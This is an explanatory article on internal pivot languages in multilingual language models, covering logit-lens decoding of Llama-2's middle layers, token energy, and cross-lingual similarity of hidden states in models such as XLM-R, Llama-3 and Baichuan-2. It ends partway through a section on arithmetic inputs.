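# Internal pivot languages in multilingual language models

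## What is an internal pivot language?

An internal pivot language is a language that the intermediate states of a multilingual language model resemble or pass through, although neither the prompt nor the answer needs to be in that language. The best-known example comes from Llama-2, a family of openly available language models that Meta released in 2023. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 a prompt that contained no English. It listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur" and a blank for its translation. Llama-2 correctly filled the blank with "花", but when the researchers decoded the model's middle layers as though the computation had stopped there, they got the English word "flower".

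Papers on the subject also use the terms "latent language" and "hub language". The most obvious possible cause is the training text, since English makes up 89.70% of Llama-2's two trillion tokens (roughly, words and pieces of words) and Chinese 0.13%. One claim is that a model thinks in English and translates at the end, and Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 ERR News report that made almost exactly this claim about Estonian. Checking it requires a definition of "in English", because a middle layer contains only lists of numbers, not words in any language.

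### Tokens, hidden states and the logit lens

A language model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in Llama-2 has 32,000 entries. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word or a Chinese character. A token doesn't always identify a language, because some tokens, such as "an", are common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore built prompts whose correct continuation was obvious and belonged to only one language.

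The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest, and passes these vectors through a stack of 32 to 80 layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to what was there. If h(i, j) is the vector at token position i after layer j, then

h(i, j) = h(i, j−1) + f_j( h(1, j−1), …, h(i, j−1) )

where f_j is the function that layer j applies to that position and all earlier ones. The vector h is the *hidden state*.

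After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at position i to predict the token at position i+1. It rescales this vector to a standard length and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For a toy vocabulary of three words, with invented scores of 6 for "flower", 4 for "花" and 1 for "dog", the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and less than 1%.

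Next-token training compares that final distribution, at each position in real text, with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the numbers inside every layer to make that token more probable. It does not directly constrain the hidden state at a middle layer, such as layer 20, so that state can take any form that helps the final prediction, whichever language it resembles.

All the hidden states in a model have the same length, so nothing stops a researcher from multiplying a middle one by the unembedding matrix too. This is the *logit lens*, a technique that dates from 2020:

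softmax( W_U · norm(h) )

Here h comes from a middle layer, and norm is the rescaling step that the model usually applies only at the end. The output is a probability distribution over all tokens in the vocabulary for each layer and position. "Flower" was the most probable token in several of these distributions for the "fleur" prompt.

The logit lens has two weaknesses that matter for all work that relies on it. First, the unembedding matrix was fitted to final states, and a middle layer may encode the same information differently. Layers add to the vector rather than rewrite it, which tends to keep the encoding stable but doesn't guarantee it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Second, the lens picks up only the part of a hidden state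 that affects token scores. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and much of it can lie in directions nearly at right angles to the relevant rows of W_U. That part barely affects the lens's output, but it may hold information about the context or the target language that later layers use.

So "the middle layers decode to English" means only that an English token would get the highest score if this vector were a final state. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) point out that researchers infer a latent language and never observe it. They write the estimate as a probability q(ℓ) that a hidden state "belongs to" language ℓ. They don't treat q as ground truth, because different ways of computing it can give different answers for the same hidden state.

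### Pivots that somebody chose

People have long used English deliberately as a go-between. A translation system trained on little paired Finnish and Korean text can translate Finnish into English, then English into Korean. Someone using a language model can have a prompt translated into English first, or leave it in its original language and instruct the model to reason step by step in English before answering. Wendler and colleagues list both prompting methods among those that improve results in languages other than English.

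In each of these arrangements, a person chose English, and at some point there is English text that anyone can read. Neither is true of Llama-2. Nobody told the model to go through English, the training procedure did not reward it for doing so in the middle layers, and the "flower" exists only once a researcher applies the lens. In this sense, nobody explicitly trained the model to use a pivot, but the training text was 89.70% English, which almost certainly influenced the choice of language.

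Explicit pivots are also useful here because their drawbacks are easy to see. Whatever passes through an English word picks up that word's ambiguities. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) gives the example of WordNet, a database of English word senses that people have translated into other languages. English "bank" can mean a place for money or the side of a river, but French uses "banque" for the first and "rive" for the second.

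*Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) measured a similar loss in image generation. The study used 17 English homonyms whose 37 senses all have separate words in Russian. A short Russian prompt was therefore unambiguous, but the pipeline translated it into English before generating the image, and this pivot removed the information about which sense was meant. An unrequested sense appeared in 50% of the generations.

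### Three hypotheses about the middle layers

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) describes three possibilities for what a model does between reading a prompt and producing a word.

1. **The dominant-language hypothesis.** The model works in a space centred on the language with the largest share of its training text, whatever the prompt is in. Middle layers should then decode to that language, and a model with a different dominant language should show a different pivot.
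2. **The language-neutral hypothesis.** The model works in a space that belongs to no language. English "cat" and French "chat" lead to the same internal representation of the animal.
3. **The input-language hypothesis.** The prompt sets the space. French goes through French-like states and Chinese through Chinese-like ones.

For the language-neutral hypothesis there is a tidy mathematical version. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, consider a hidden state that is a sum of two independent parts,

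z(concept, language) = z(concept) + z(language)

with the parts lying in perpendicular subspaces, so that either can change while the other stays put. The alternative is that concept and language are entangled and no such sum exists. A model of that kind would need separate machinery for each pair of languages, one circuit to turn French words into Chinese and another to turn German words into Chinese.

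The two cases make different predictions about averages. Suppose a researcher averages the hidden states for "cat" from prompts in five languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the concept part is the same in all five and survives the averaging, while the language parts blur together. If concept and language are entangled, the mean is a mixture of five different representations, and the model should have trouble using it. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to copying a representation from one prompt into another. If the representation were language-specific, it could not change the concept in the answer without also changing the output language.

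In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme form of the input-language hypothesis, in which the model divides its vector space into disjoint regions and processes each kind of input in its own region. They reject this form in favour of a shared space.

The three options may not be mutually exclusive. Körner and colleagues summarise work by several research groups that describes multilingual processing in three stages: the early layers map the input language into a shared space, the middle layers process the content there, and the late layers map the result to the output language. On this account, the earliest layers can fit the input-language hypothesis, and the dispute is about the middle layers. The answer might also change during training, since a model could start with separate representations for each language and merge them later.

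Even for the middle layers, the distinction between the dominant-language and language-neutral hypotheses is blurry. Schut and colleagues argue that models work in an English-centred space, and they cite the Llama-2 study as evidence for the *language-neutral* hypothesis. Wendler and colleagues took an intermediate position in that study, concluding that the model works in concepts that are biased towards English. Part of the disagreement may arise because Wendler and colleagues looked at single-token answers, while Schut and colleagues looked at whole generated sentences. The same ambiguity comes up in work on multi-step problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) interprets the similarity of hidden states to their English counterparts as a sign of an English-centred pathway, but a state can be close to its English counterpart without representing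 an English word.

### An English word, or a concept that lies near one?

There are two ways to interpret the "flower" in the middle layers of Llama-2. On the stronger interpretation, English is a *lexical pivot*, meaning that the model selects the English word and then translates it into Chinese. On the weaker one, English is a *semantic pivot*. The model works with the concept of a flower, and the vector for that concept is nearer to the token "flower" than to "花". The logit lens shows "flower" because it can only output tokens and that is the nearest one. Wendler and colleagues prefer the weaker interpretation, describing English as a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

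The logit lens cannot distinguish between them, since it would return "flower" either way. A test could distinguish them by using two meanings that share a word in English but not in either of the other languages, such as the two senses of "bank". The model would translate "banque" and "rive" from French into Chinese, which also has different words for the two. If the model converts each one into the English token "bank" and translates that, it loses the difference and should mix up the Chinese words about as badly as the image generator mixed up its homonyms. If it works with concepts, the two senses stay separate and both translations come out right, even if the lens shows "bank" for both along the way.

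A correct answer would rule out only the strict version of the lexical pivot. The model might select "bank" and store the context elsewhere in the vector, in which case the two interpretations would differ little.

Real models make mistakes that seem to come from the meanings of English words. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, give the example of the French "cravate", which means only a necktie. A model used it in a sentence about trees fastened together "avec des cravates", as if it had all the meanings of the English "tie". They translated 100 English words with many senses into nine languages and had 16 models produce five meanings for each translated word. A second model then checked the meanings against dictionaries of the target language. The share of invalid meanings ranged from 20% for the best model to 41% for the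 worst, and about 70% of the rejected meanings appeared in English dictionaries.

A lexical pivot would produce this kind of error, but the error is far from proof of one. The researchers chose words whose English translations are ambiguous and always asked for five meanings, which pushes a model to make some up when a word has fewer. A semantic pivot could also produce the same mistakes. If the vectors for "cravate" and "tie" lie close together, the model may attribute senses of one to the other without ever selecting an English word. Badanin and colleagues suggest such closeness as the likely reason, but make no definite claim about the cause.

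Körner and colleagues describe the opposite case, an ambiguity in French that English lacks. "Avocat" means both attorney and avocado. When translating the word into English, their model chose "avocado", but the dataset's answer was "attorney". They then replaced the word's hidden state with an average of states for the same concept, taken from translation prompts in other languages, excluding English, and the output switched to "attorney". The replacement evidently carried a particular sense, which counts against the idea that the model represents meanings separately for each language. The result is weaker evidence on whether the pivot is lexical or semantic, because the model could have used English internally when processing the prompts that supplied the average.

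### A shared space does not need a pivot

If a model represents "flower", "fleur" and "花" in nearly the same way, it has a *shared concept space*. The claim that it has a pivot language is stronger. Wu and colleagues state the two as separate conditions, and each can be tested without the other.

The condition for a shared space compares sentences with sentences. A sentence in one language should have a hidden state more similar to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence in the translation's language:

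sim( sentence, its translation ) > sim( sentence, unrelated sentence )

The condition for a pivot compares a hidden state with tokens. Take a model with mostly English training text and give it the beginning of a Chinese sentence that means "This paper is so hard to". Its hidden state should lie nearer to the English token "write" than to the Chinese token for the same continuation:

sim( state, dominant-language token ) > sim( state, input-language token )

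A model could satisfy the first inequality but not the second. Its representations of a meaning would coincide across languages but be no closer in the vector space to English words than to words in any other language.

BLOOM, a multilingual model with a fairly balanced mix of training languages, may be such a case. Wu and colleagues found that translations have similar hidden states in BLOOM, as they do in Llama-2, but no language clearly dominates when they decode its middle layers. The nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found the logit lens unreliable on some models, including BLOOM, so the lens could be missing a lean toward English. The similarity between translations is a more reliable finding, because that comparison doesn't use the unembedding matrix.

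## What words appear when the middle layers of Llama-2 are decoded?

The "flower" example came from a single prompt. Wendler and colleagues ran several hundred prompts through Llama-2 and decoded every layer to find out how often English words appear in the middle layers, and in which ones.

Llama-2 is old by now, but it suits this question because Meta disclosed its mix of training languages. Few developers do this, as *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) points out. Meta's paper, *Llama 2* (2023), lists "unknown" as the largest category after English, at 8.38%, and part of that is programming code. German follows at 0.17% and French at 0.16%, while Russian and Chinese have the same tiny share. The training data contains about 690 times as much English as Chinese, but the Chinese text still comes to about 2.6 billion tokens, and Llama-2 can do simple tasks in Chinese.

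Wendler and colleagues tested all three sizes of Llama-2, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 32, 40 and 80 layers.

### Three tasks with one obvious answer

The prompt that produced "flower" looked like this. The English glosses on the right were not part of it.

```
Français: "vertu" - 中文: "德"       (virtue)
Français: "siège" - 中文: "座"       (seat)
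Français: "neige" - 中文: "雪"       (snow)
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"    (mountain)
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "          (flower)
```

The prompt stops right after an opening quotation mark, so the next token should begin the translation. The researchers applied the logit lens to the hidden state at that last position after every layer. They built one prompt per word and drew its four solved examples at random from the other words.

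Their repetition task uses the same format with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy "花". The cloze task asks the model to fill in a missing word. The researchers had GPT-4 write an English sentence beginning with the target word, then blanked out the word and translated the sentence with DeepL. The sentence for "flower" describes something that is often given as a gift and grows in gardens. Each cloze prompt has two solved examples before the blank.

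The researchers needed tasks this easy so that they knew in advance which two words to look for in each layer.

The test words also had to be single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary. If an answer starts with a fragment, the lens shows only that fragment, which may begin many other words. This requirement is especially hard to meet in Chinese. According to *Ziya2* (2023), which describes a Chinese-focused model built on Llama-2, the original vocabulary has just over 600 Chinese tokens, and Llama-2 usually needs two to four tokens for a single Chinese character. Many of these tokens are raw bytes. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) notes that byte tokens in the first LLaMA are also used for other languages, so a byte alone doesn't reveal the language of the next word.

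Wendler and colleagues searched Llama-2's vocabulary and found 139 single-token Chinese words, mostly nouns, that have single-token English translations. They translated these words into German, French and Russian and dropped any that began with the same token as the English word. The French "photographier", for example, shares "photo" with "photograph", so "photo" in a middle layer could count for either language. That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Only 43% of the German words, 55% of the French and 13% of the Russian are single tokens, which makes Chinese the cleanest case.

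### How to read a language off a layer

For Chinese and English, the probability of a language at a given layer is simply the probability that the lens assigns to that language's word for the answer:

P( language = ℓ | h ) = P( next token = the answer's word in ℓ | h )

Suppose the lens gives "flower" 60% and "花" 5% at some layer, with the other 35% spread over the rest of the vocabulary (invented numbers). English then scores 0.60 and Chinese 0.05. The scores don't add up to 1 because they count only the probability of the English and Chinese words for this answer. A layer that decoded to unrelated English words would score close to zero for English.

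For words of several tokens, the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word:

P( language = ℓ | h ) = Σ P( next token = t | h ), for all t in Start(w)

Start(w) is the set of tokens that are prefixes of the word w, with or without a leading space. For Chinese and Russian, it also includes tokens for the first byte of the word. This measure is generous because a one- or two-letter prefix also begins many unrelated words. Restricting the Chinese set to single-token words with single-token translations keeps that problem small.

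For each task and model size, averaging the scores over all prompts gives one curve for English and one for the target language, showing how each language's probability changes from layer to layer.

### English first, then Chinese

For translation into Chinese, the researchers pooled 353 prompts with German, French or Russian source words. All three model sizes show the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart has noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply and then declines. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes the English word's, and rises steeply in the last five layers. The cloze task gives similar curves.

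Source-language words do not appear when the middle layers are decoded. When the model translates from French to Chinese, the French word has zero probability at every layer. This is evidence against the input-language hypothesis, at least at the position where the model is about to answer.

Wendler and colleagues also measured the entropy of each distribution, which shows how widely the lens spreads its probability over the vocabulary:

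H = −Σ p(t) · log₂ p(t)

An entropy of H bits is equivalent to a choice between 2^H equally likely tokens. For a vocabulary of 32,000, the maximum is about 15 bits. In the early layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, the entropy is about 14 bits, equivalent to some 16,000 equally likely tokens, so the lens finds almost nothing there. It then drops to 1 or 2 bits, equivalent to two to four tokens. The researchers used these changes to divide the model into three phases:

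| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Leading language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | low | rises to about 30% | Chinese |

Entropy falls as English becomes more probable. In the middle layers, the lens puts most of its probability on very few tokens, so "flower" is not just the narrow winner among thousands of weak candidates.

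The researchers also plotted the path of the hidden states through the layers. They defined the distance between a hidden state and a token as −log P, so more probable tokens are nearer, and used a standard scaling method to show these distances in two dimensions. English and Chinese tokens formed separate clusters. For German-to-Chinese translation, the paths passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. The plot doesn't independently confirm the decoding results, because its distances come from the same lens. But it suggests that a state that favours "flower" also raises the probability of other English words.

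Other models show the same pattern. Wendler and colleagues got the same result with Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that in newer 7-billion-parameter models on the Chinese cloze task, English is dominant around layer 24 and Chinese takes over later. Bayazit and colleagues repeated the translation measurement on Llama-2 and two models with stronger multilingual abilities, Aya-23 and Apertus, and found that English competed with the target language most in Llama-2. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) copied hidden states between runs of Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1, and also found that the middle layers defaulted to English before the models shifted to the target language.

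### Token energy

If layer 60 decodes to "flower" with high probability, that could mean the hidden state has more or less become the English word. To check this, Wendler and colleagues measured how much of the state points towards any tokens in the vocabulary.

The angle between a hidden state and a token's vector (its row in the unembedding matrix) has a cosine, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *Token energy*, E, compares the average squared cosine between the state and all tokens with the average among the tokens themselves:

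E(h)² = mean of cos²( h, token ) / mean of cos²( token, token )

In matrix form, with v tokens in the vocabulary and Û for the unembedding matrix after scaling each row to length 1, this is

E(h)² = [ (1/v) · ‖Ûh‖² / ‖h‖² ] / [ (1/v²) · ‖ÛÛᵀ‖² ]

where the last norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A state at right angles to every token has an energy of 0, and a state that is as well aligned with the vocabulary as a typical token vector has an energy of 1, or 100%.

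A toy example with three dimensions and two tokens illustrates E. Let "flower" be (1, 0, 0) and "dog" be (0, 1, 0). Among the four possible pairs of tokens, including each token with itself, the squared cosines are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. The squared cosines of the hidden state (0.6, 0, 0.8) with the two tokens are 0.36 and 0, with a mean of 0.18. So E² is 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36, and E is 60%. The lens ranks "flower" first, with a score of 0.6 against zero for "dog". The 0.8 in the third dimension affects neither score, so changing it to −0.8 would not change the lens's output.

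In the largest Llama-2, token energy (E) stays at about 20% until layer 70, then climbs to about 30% just as the predictions switch from English to Chinese. E² more than doubles, from about 0.04 to 0.09.

A state with so little token energy can still yield a confident prediction because the vectors are long. After rescaling, a hidden state in this model has a length of about 90 and a token vector about 1.5, and a token's score is the product of the two lengths and the cosine between the vectors. A cosine of only 0.1 with "flower" therefore gives that token a score of about 14. If every other token scored zero, the softmax would assign "flower" a probability of about 97%.

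Wendler and colleagues prefer a semantic pivot to a lexical one mainly because energy stayed flat for 30 layers, through the English phase, and rose only when Chinese took over. If the model first translated "fleur" into English and then translated the English word into Chinese, one would expect the state to move close to the vector for "flower" and energy to rise during the English phase. Most of the state in that phase must therefore consist of something other than an English word. The researchers suggest that it holds the concept, along with information about the context and the target language.

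The argument is good but not conclusive. Even in the last layers, when the model has selected a Chinese word, energy reaches only about 30%, which is about ten percentage points more than in a state where it supposedly hasn't selected one. And a model that did select "flower" at layer 60 would still have to store that the answer should be in Chinese, which would keep the energy down. The measurement rules out a state that contains an English word and little else, but not one that contains an English word along with a lot of other information.

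*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) gives separate evidence that Llama-2 uses directions that barely affect the lens. Cancedda isolated the 5% of directions with the least influence on token scores. Removing them from the 13-billion-parameter model made its predictions much worse, but the damage came mainly from removing them at the marker at the start of the text, which receives attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Swapping these directions between prompts at all other positions did not cause the same jump in errors. The results show that parts of the hidden state can be important while barely affecting the lens, but they don't show that concepts are stored there.

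### The "concept space" model

Wendler and colleagues combined these findings into a conceptual model in which the hidden state moves through an input space, a concept space and an output space.

In the input space (layers 1–40), the model joins tokens into words and words into larger units. It hasn't started predicting the next token, so its hidden state is nearly orthogonal to the output token vectors. Joining tokens probably takes up only a small part of this phase. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that it is largely complete by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6, 19% of the way through the network, for six-token words. If the largest Llama-2 is similar, most of its first 40 layers do something else, such as working out what the examples in the prompt have in common.

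In the concept space (layers 41–70), the state represents an idea. It lies near all the tokens that can express the idea, including synonyms and translations, but nearest to the English ones. In the output space (layers 71–80), the model turns the concept into a word of the target language and discards whatever it doesn't need to predict the next token, so token energy rises.

The researchers illustrate the model with a globe. All tokens sit on the equator, with English on the left and Chinese on the right. The front-to-back axis represents a concept, here sweetness, and the vertical axis holds context. The hidden state starts at the north pole, at right angles to every token. It first moves toward "sweet", which happens to be closer to the English token than to the Chinese one, and then turns along the equator to the Chinese side. English ranks ahead of Chinese midway only because of where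 its tokens lie, without the model having to select an English word.

This sketch has three dimensions instead of 8,192, and Wendler and colleagues present it as a strong simplification. It is consistent with their measurements, but they did not test it by changing the hidden states to see how the answer changed. They attribute the position of the English tokens to the amount of English in the training text. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they compared models of different sizes trained on the same mix of languages.

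### The exception: repeating a Chinese word

English words appear in the middle layers even when Llama-2 only has to copy a German, French or Russian word. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model may need to process the meaning of the examples to identify the task as copying, and that this processing takes place in the concept space. The English phase is weaker than in the other tasks, though, and for Chinese, the probability of the Chinese word rises together with that of its English counterpart, or even faster.

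The researchers think the way words are split into tokens may be responsible. All the Chinese words in the test are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. If a language has its own token for a word, the model may rely less on going through English. On this view, a vocabulary that splits up most non-English words pushes the model towards English-leaning states.

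Their own results for Estonian make this explanation doubtful. Only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, so Estonian should show a long English phase. But in the repetition task it behaved most like Chinese, with the Estonian word already more probable than the English one in the middle layers. In translation, Estonian followed the usual pattern of English first. Although the researchers tested Estonian only on the smallest Llama-2, and the generous scoring of prefixes may have inflated its probability, the number of tokens per word can't be the whole explanation.

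The model may instead copy the word without using its meaning. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified some attention heads (the components that move information between positions) that copy the next token exactly and others that copy the meaning of a whole word, as they report in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. When they disabled the heads for exact copying, the model could no longer repeat nonsense tokens but could still translate. Disabling the heads for meanings impaired translation but not exact copying. The model could therefore copy a Chinese word exactly and largely bypass the concept space. Feucht and colleagues did not test this on Wendler's prompts, and it does not explain why the model would not copy German, French and Russian words the same way.

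### Limits of the experiment

Wendler and colleagues describe their tasks as "toy-like". Each prompt asks for one common word, and Chinese words were included only if both they and their English translations were single tokens. This selects for concepts that English expresses in one frequent word. The study doesn't test grammar, longer passages, or words that lack a close English equivalent. Such words would be a harder test for an English-leaning concept space. Schut and colleagues later applied the logit lens to open-ended text.

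The results also depend on the model's ability. On the Estonian cloze task, Llama-2-7B had a success probability of 0% after the last layer, so the researchers could not examine how it normally reaches a correct answer. They suspect that Estonian may be too rare in the training text, but add that accepting synonyms or having people write the sentences might have improved the score.

The most serious limitation of the lens is that it cannot detect parts of the hidden state that don't correspond to vocabulary tokens. Token energy is low throughout the English phase, so the lens misses most of the hidden state there. Token energy indicates how large the missing part is, but not what it contains. Wendler and colleagues considered using the tuned lens instead but rejected it because its training pulls each layer towards the final answer, which could erase the English words they were looking for.

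## Do sentences with the same meaning lie close together inside a model?

The logit lens misses much of the information in a hidden state with low token energy. Comparing hidden states directly avoids this problem because it uses the whole vector and doesn't involve the vocabulary. If a Chinese sentence and its English translation had similar vectors, that would be evidence for a shared concept space, whichever tokens the lens returned.

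A sentence has a hidden state at every token, so researchers first reduce it to a single vector. Some use the state at the last token, while others average over all tokens. They then usually measure closeness with cosine similarity, the same cosine that token energy is based on:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1.

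### Why raw similarity misleads

Hidden states often point in similar directions whatever the text is about. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) describes a hypothetical model in which the average cosine between two random words is 0.99. In that model, two words with a cosine as high as 0.95 would be less alike than an average random pair.

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a small number of "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine between any two tokens, which can make very different vectors look similar. For example, the invented vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have opposite values in the second dimension, but their cosine is 0.98 because the values in the first are so much larger. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with a cosine of −1. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that the average cosine between random points in a dataset also depends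 heavily on the mean of the data, and falls to about zero once the mean is subtracted.

Multilingual studies therefore need a baseline from unrelated sentences. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) computes the average cosine similarity for 2,000 Finnish-English translation pairs, then does the same for each Finnish sentence paired with 50 random English ones. Only the difference between the two averages shows whether translations lie closer together than random pairs.

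Retrieval is a harder test because the correct translation has to be the nearest of all candidates, not just nearer than average. Some sentences are the nearest neighbours of many unrelated ones, so *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) uses a score that corrects for how close each sentence is to its neighbours in general. *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) found that retrieval in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 works best in the middle layers, but average accuracy over 1,190 language pairs was below 50%, so another sentence was often nearer than the correct translation.

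### Subtracting each language's mean

Even with a baseline, the language of a sentence can hide its meaning. The table gives invented two-dimensional vectors for four sentences. The English mean is (4, 0) and the French mean is (0, 4).

| Sentence | Vector | Cosine with "The cat is asleep" | Vector minus its language's mean | Cosine after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat is asleep | (3, 1) | – | (−1, 1) | – |
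| Taxes have risen | (5, −1) | 0.87 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Le chat dort | (−1, 5) | 0.12 | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Les impôts ont augmenté | (1, 3) | 0.60 | (1, −1) | −1 |

Before the subtraction, the nearest neighbour of "The cat is asleep" is the English sentence about taxes, followed by the French sentence about taxes, with the correct translation last. After the subtraction, the translation is a perfect match.

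Each vector is the sum of a language part and a meaning part, and the meaning part is identical in both languages. Dumas and colleagues describe this additive structure, but here the two parts are not perpendicular. As a result, the raw cosines make it look as if the model keeps its languages apart and hardly represents meaning across them.

In a real model, the language part probably varies from sentence to sentence, so subtracting a mean removes only its average. The subtraction also requires knowing which language each sentence is in.

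### Early evidence from mBERT and XLM-R

Researchers studied this geometry before anyone applied the logit lens to Llama-2. They mostly worked with mBERT and XLM-R, two multilingual *encoders*. An encoder reads a whole text at once and learns by filling in hidden words, so results from these models may not carry over to models that predict the next token.

Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, tested whether subtracting each language's mean vector makes translations easier to find. They searched for translations among 3,000 sentences in each of six languages. Subtracting the mean raised retrieval accuracy from 77.6% to 83.8% in mBERT and from 88.3% to 92.3% in XLM-R. It also made the language harder to identify, as the accuracy of a classifier for 73 languages fell from 96.0% to 85.3% on mBERT and from 95.0% to 84.6%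 on XLM-R.

An accuracy of 85% is still far above chance, which is between 1% and 2% for 73 languages. The researchers ran a similar test on older word vectors, which give each word the same vector regardless of context, and there the subtraction cut accuracy from 99.5% to 2.3%. So a constant offset made up nearly all of the language part in those vectors, but it left much of the language part in mBERT and XLM-R unaccounted for. Most of the remaining mismatch between languages was systematic, since a linear map into the English space, fitted on at most 3,000 translations per language pair, brought retrieval to 98.3% and 99.6%.

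Libovický and colleagues point out that high retrieval accuracy doesn't require a detailed match in meaning, since spotting keywords could be enough to find a translation. They found almost no correlation between the quality of a machine translation and its cosine with the source sentence, even after subtracting the means.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, examined the rest of the language part in XLM-R. For each of 88 languages, they computed the mean and the directions in which hidden states vary most around it. Together these define the language's *subspace*, which had a median of 335 dimensions out of 768. They then forced the hidden states of one language into a subspace and measured how much worse the model's predictions became:

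- In the language's own subspace, predictions were only slightly worse.
- In another language's subspace, they were much worse.
- In another language's subspace moved to the original language's mean, they were only moderately worse, particularly in the middle layers.

In XLM-R, the representations of different languages vary in similar directions but around different centres. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages' centred subspaces was comparable to a rotation of less than five degrees.

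The language means also affect the output. When Chang and colleagues added the difference between two language means to the hidden states and projected them onto the target language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from the target language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%. Other directions carried language-independent information, such as a word's position in the text and whether it was a noun or a verb. These directions were often at right angles to each other, but Chang and colleagues caution that this is common for low-dimensional subspaces in a high-dimensional space.

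Different languages never occupy the same region of the full representation space. They overlap only when the language-specific directions are ignored, which a later layer could do by using only the directions relevant to its computation. A model can therefore have a shared concept space while its languages remain fully separable.

### The semantic hub study

Wu and colleagues extended the comparison of translations to models that predict the next token. They used 5,260 professionally translated English–Chinese sentence pairs and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2 and Llama-3, which are mainly English; Baichuan-2, which is mainly Chinese; and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. They took the hidden state at the last token as each sentence's vector.

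They also appended "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, to each sentence. English-dominant models tend to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence, which alone might have made the vectors look alike without the extra words. The added phrase probably makes unrelated sentences more similar too, so the baseline is essential.

Raw similarity between translations was high. The researchers then subtracted each layer's average similarity between non-matching pairs. Translations were still more similar than this baseline, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of all four models, including BLOOM.

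That result establishes a shared space but doesn't show what role English plays in it. To find out, Wu and colleagues took 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, cut each one off before a word, and applied the logit lens to Llama-3. They compared the probability of the actual next Chinese token with that of the first token of its English translation. In the early layers, neither was more probable than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English token was substantially more probable than the Chinese one, which overtook it only at the very end.

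This extends the "flower" result from word lists to ordinary text, but only where the next token is a complete Chinese word with a dictionary translation. In the paper's example, a Chinese sentence meaning "Today is a happy day", only the word for "today" qualifies. Such words, like the single-token words in the Llama-2 experiment, tend to have a simple English equivalent.

Their third measurement includes every token. It estimates how strongly each token w indicates a language z from how often it occurs in web text in that language, and weights these values by the lens's probabilities:

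P( z | h ) ∝ Σ P( z | w ) · P_lens( w | h ), summed over all tokens w

A token that occurs almost only in Chinese text counts almost entirely towards Chinese, while one that is common in several languages is divided among them. The researchers gave all languages equal weight beforehand, so English's share of the training text didn't raise its score. Unlike the score in the Llama-2 study, this one doesn't depend on whether the decoded word fits the context, so any typically English token counts as English, even a meaningless fragment.

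On 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese, the English-dominant models switched languages partway through processing Chinese text: their middle layers were closer to English and their final layers to Chinese. Baichuan-2 showed the reverse pattern on English text, with middle layers closer to Chinese and only the final layers closer to English. BLOOM had no clear leading language. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models behaved much like the small ones.

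The Baichuan-2 result is the most important of these for the pivot claim. If English words appeared in middle layers because of something about English itself, such as short words or simple grammar, they should also have appeared in Baichuan-2. But Baichuan-2 is only one model, and it differs from Llama in more than its mix of languages.

### Arithmetic, code and pictures

Wu and colleagues then asked whether the same thing happens with input that isn't ordinary language. They wrote sums both in digits ("5+3") and in English ("five plus three"). The two versions had similar hidden states, which isn't surprising, since "5" and "five" already have similar vectors when they enter the model. More interestingly, "5+3" was also closer to "two plus six", with which it shares no numbers, than to expressions with a different value.

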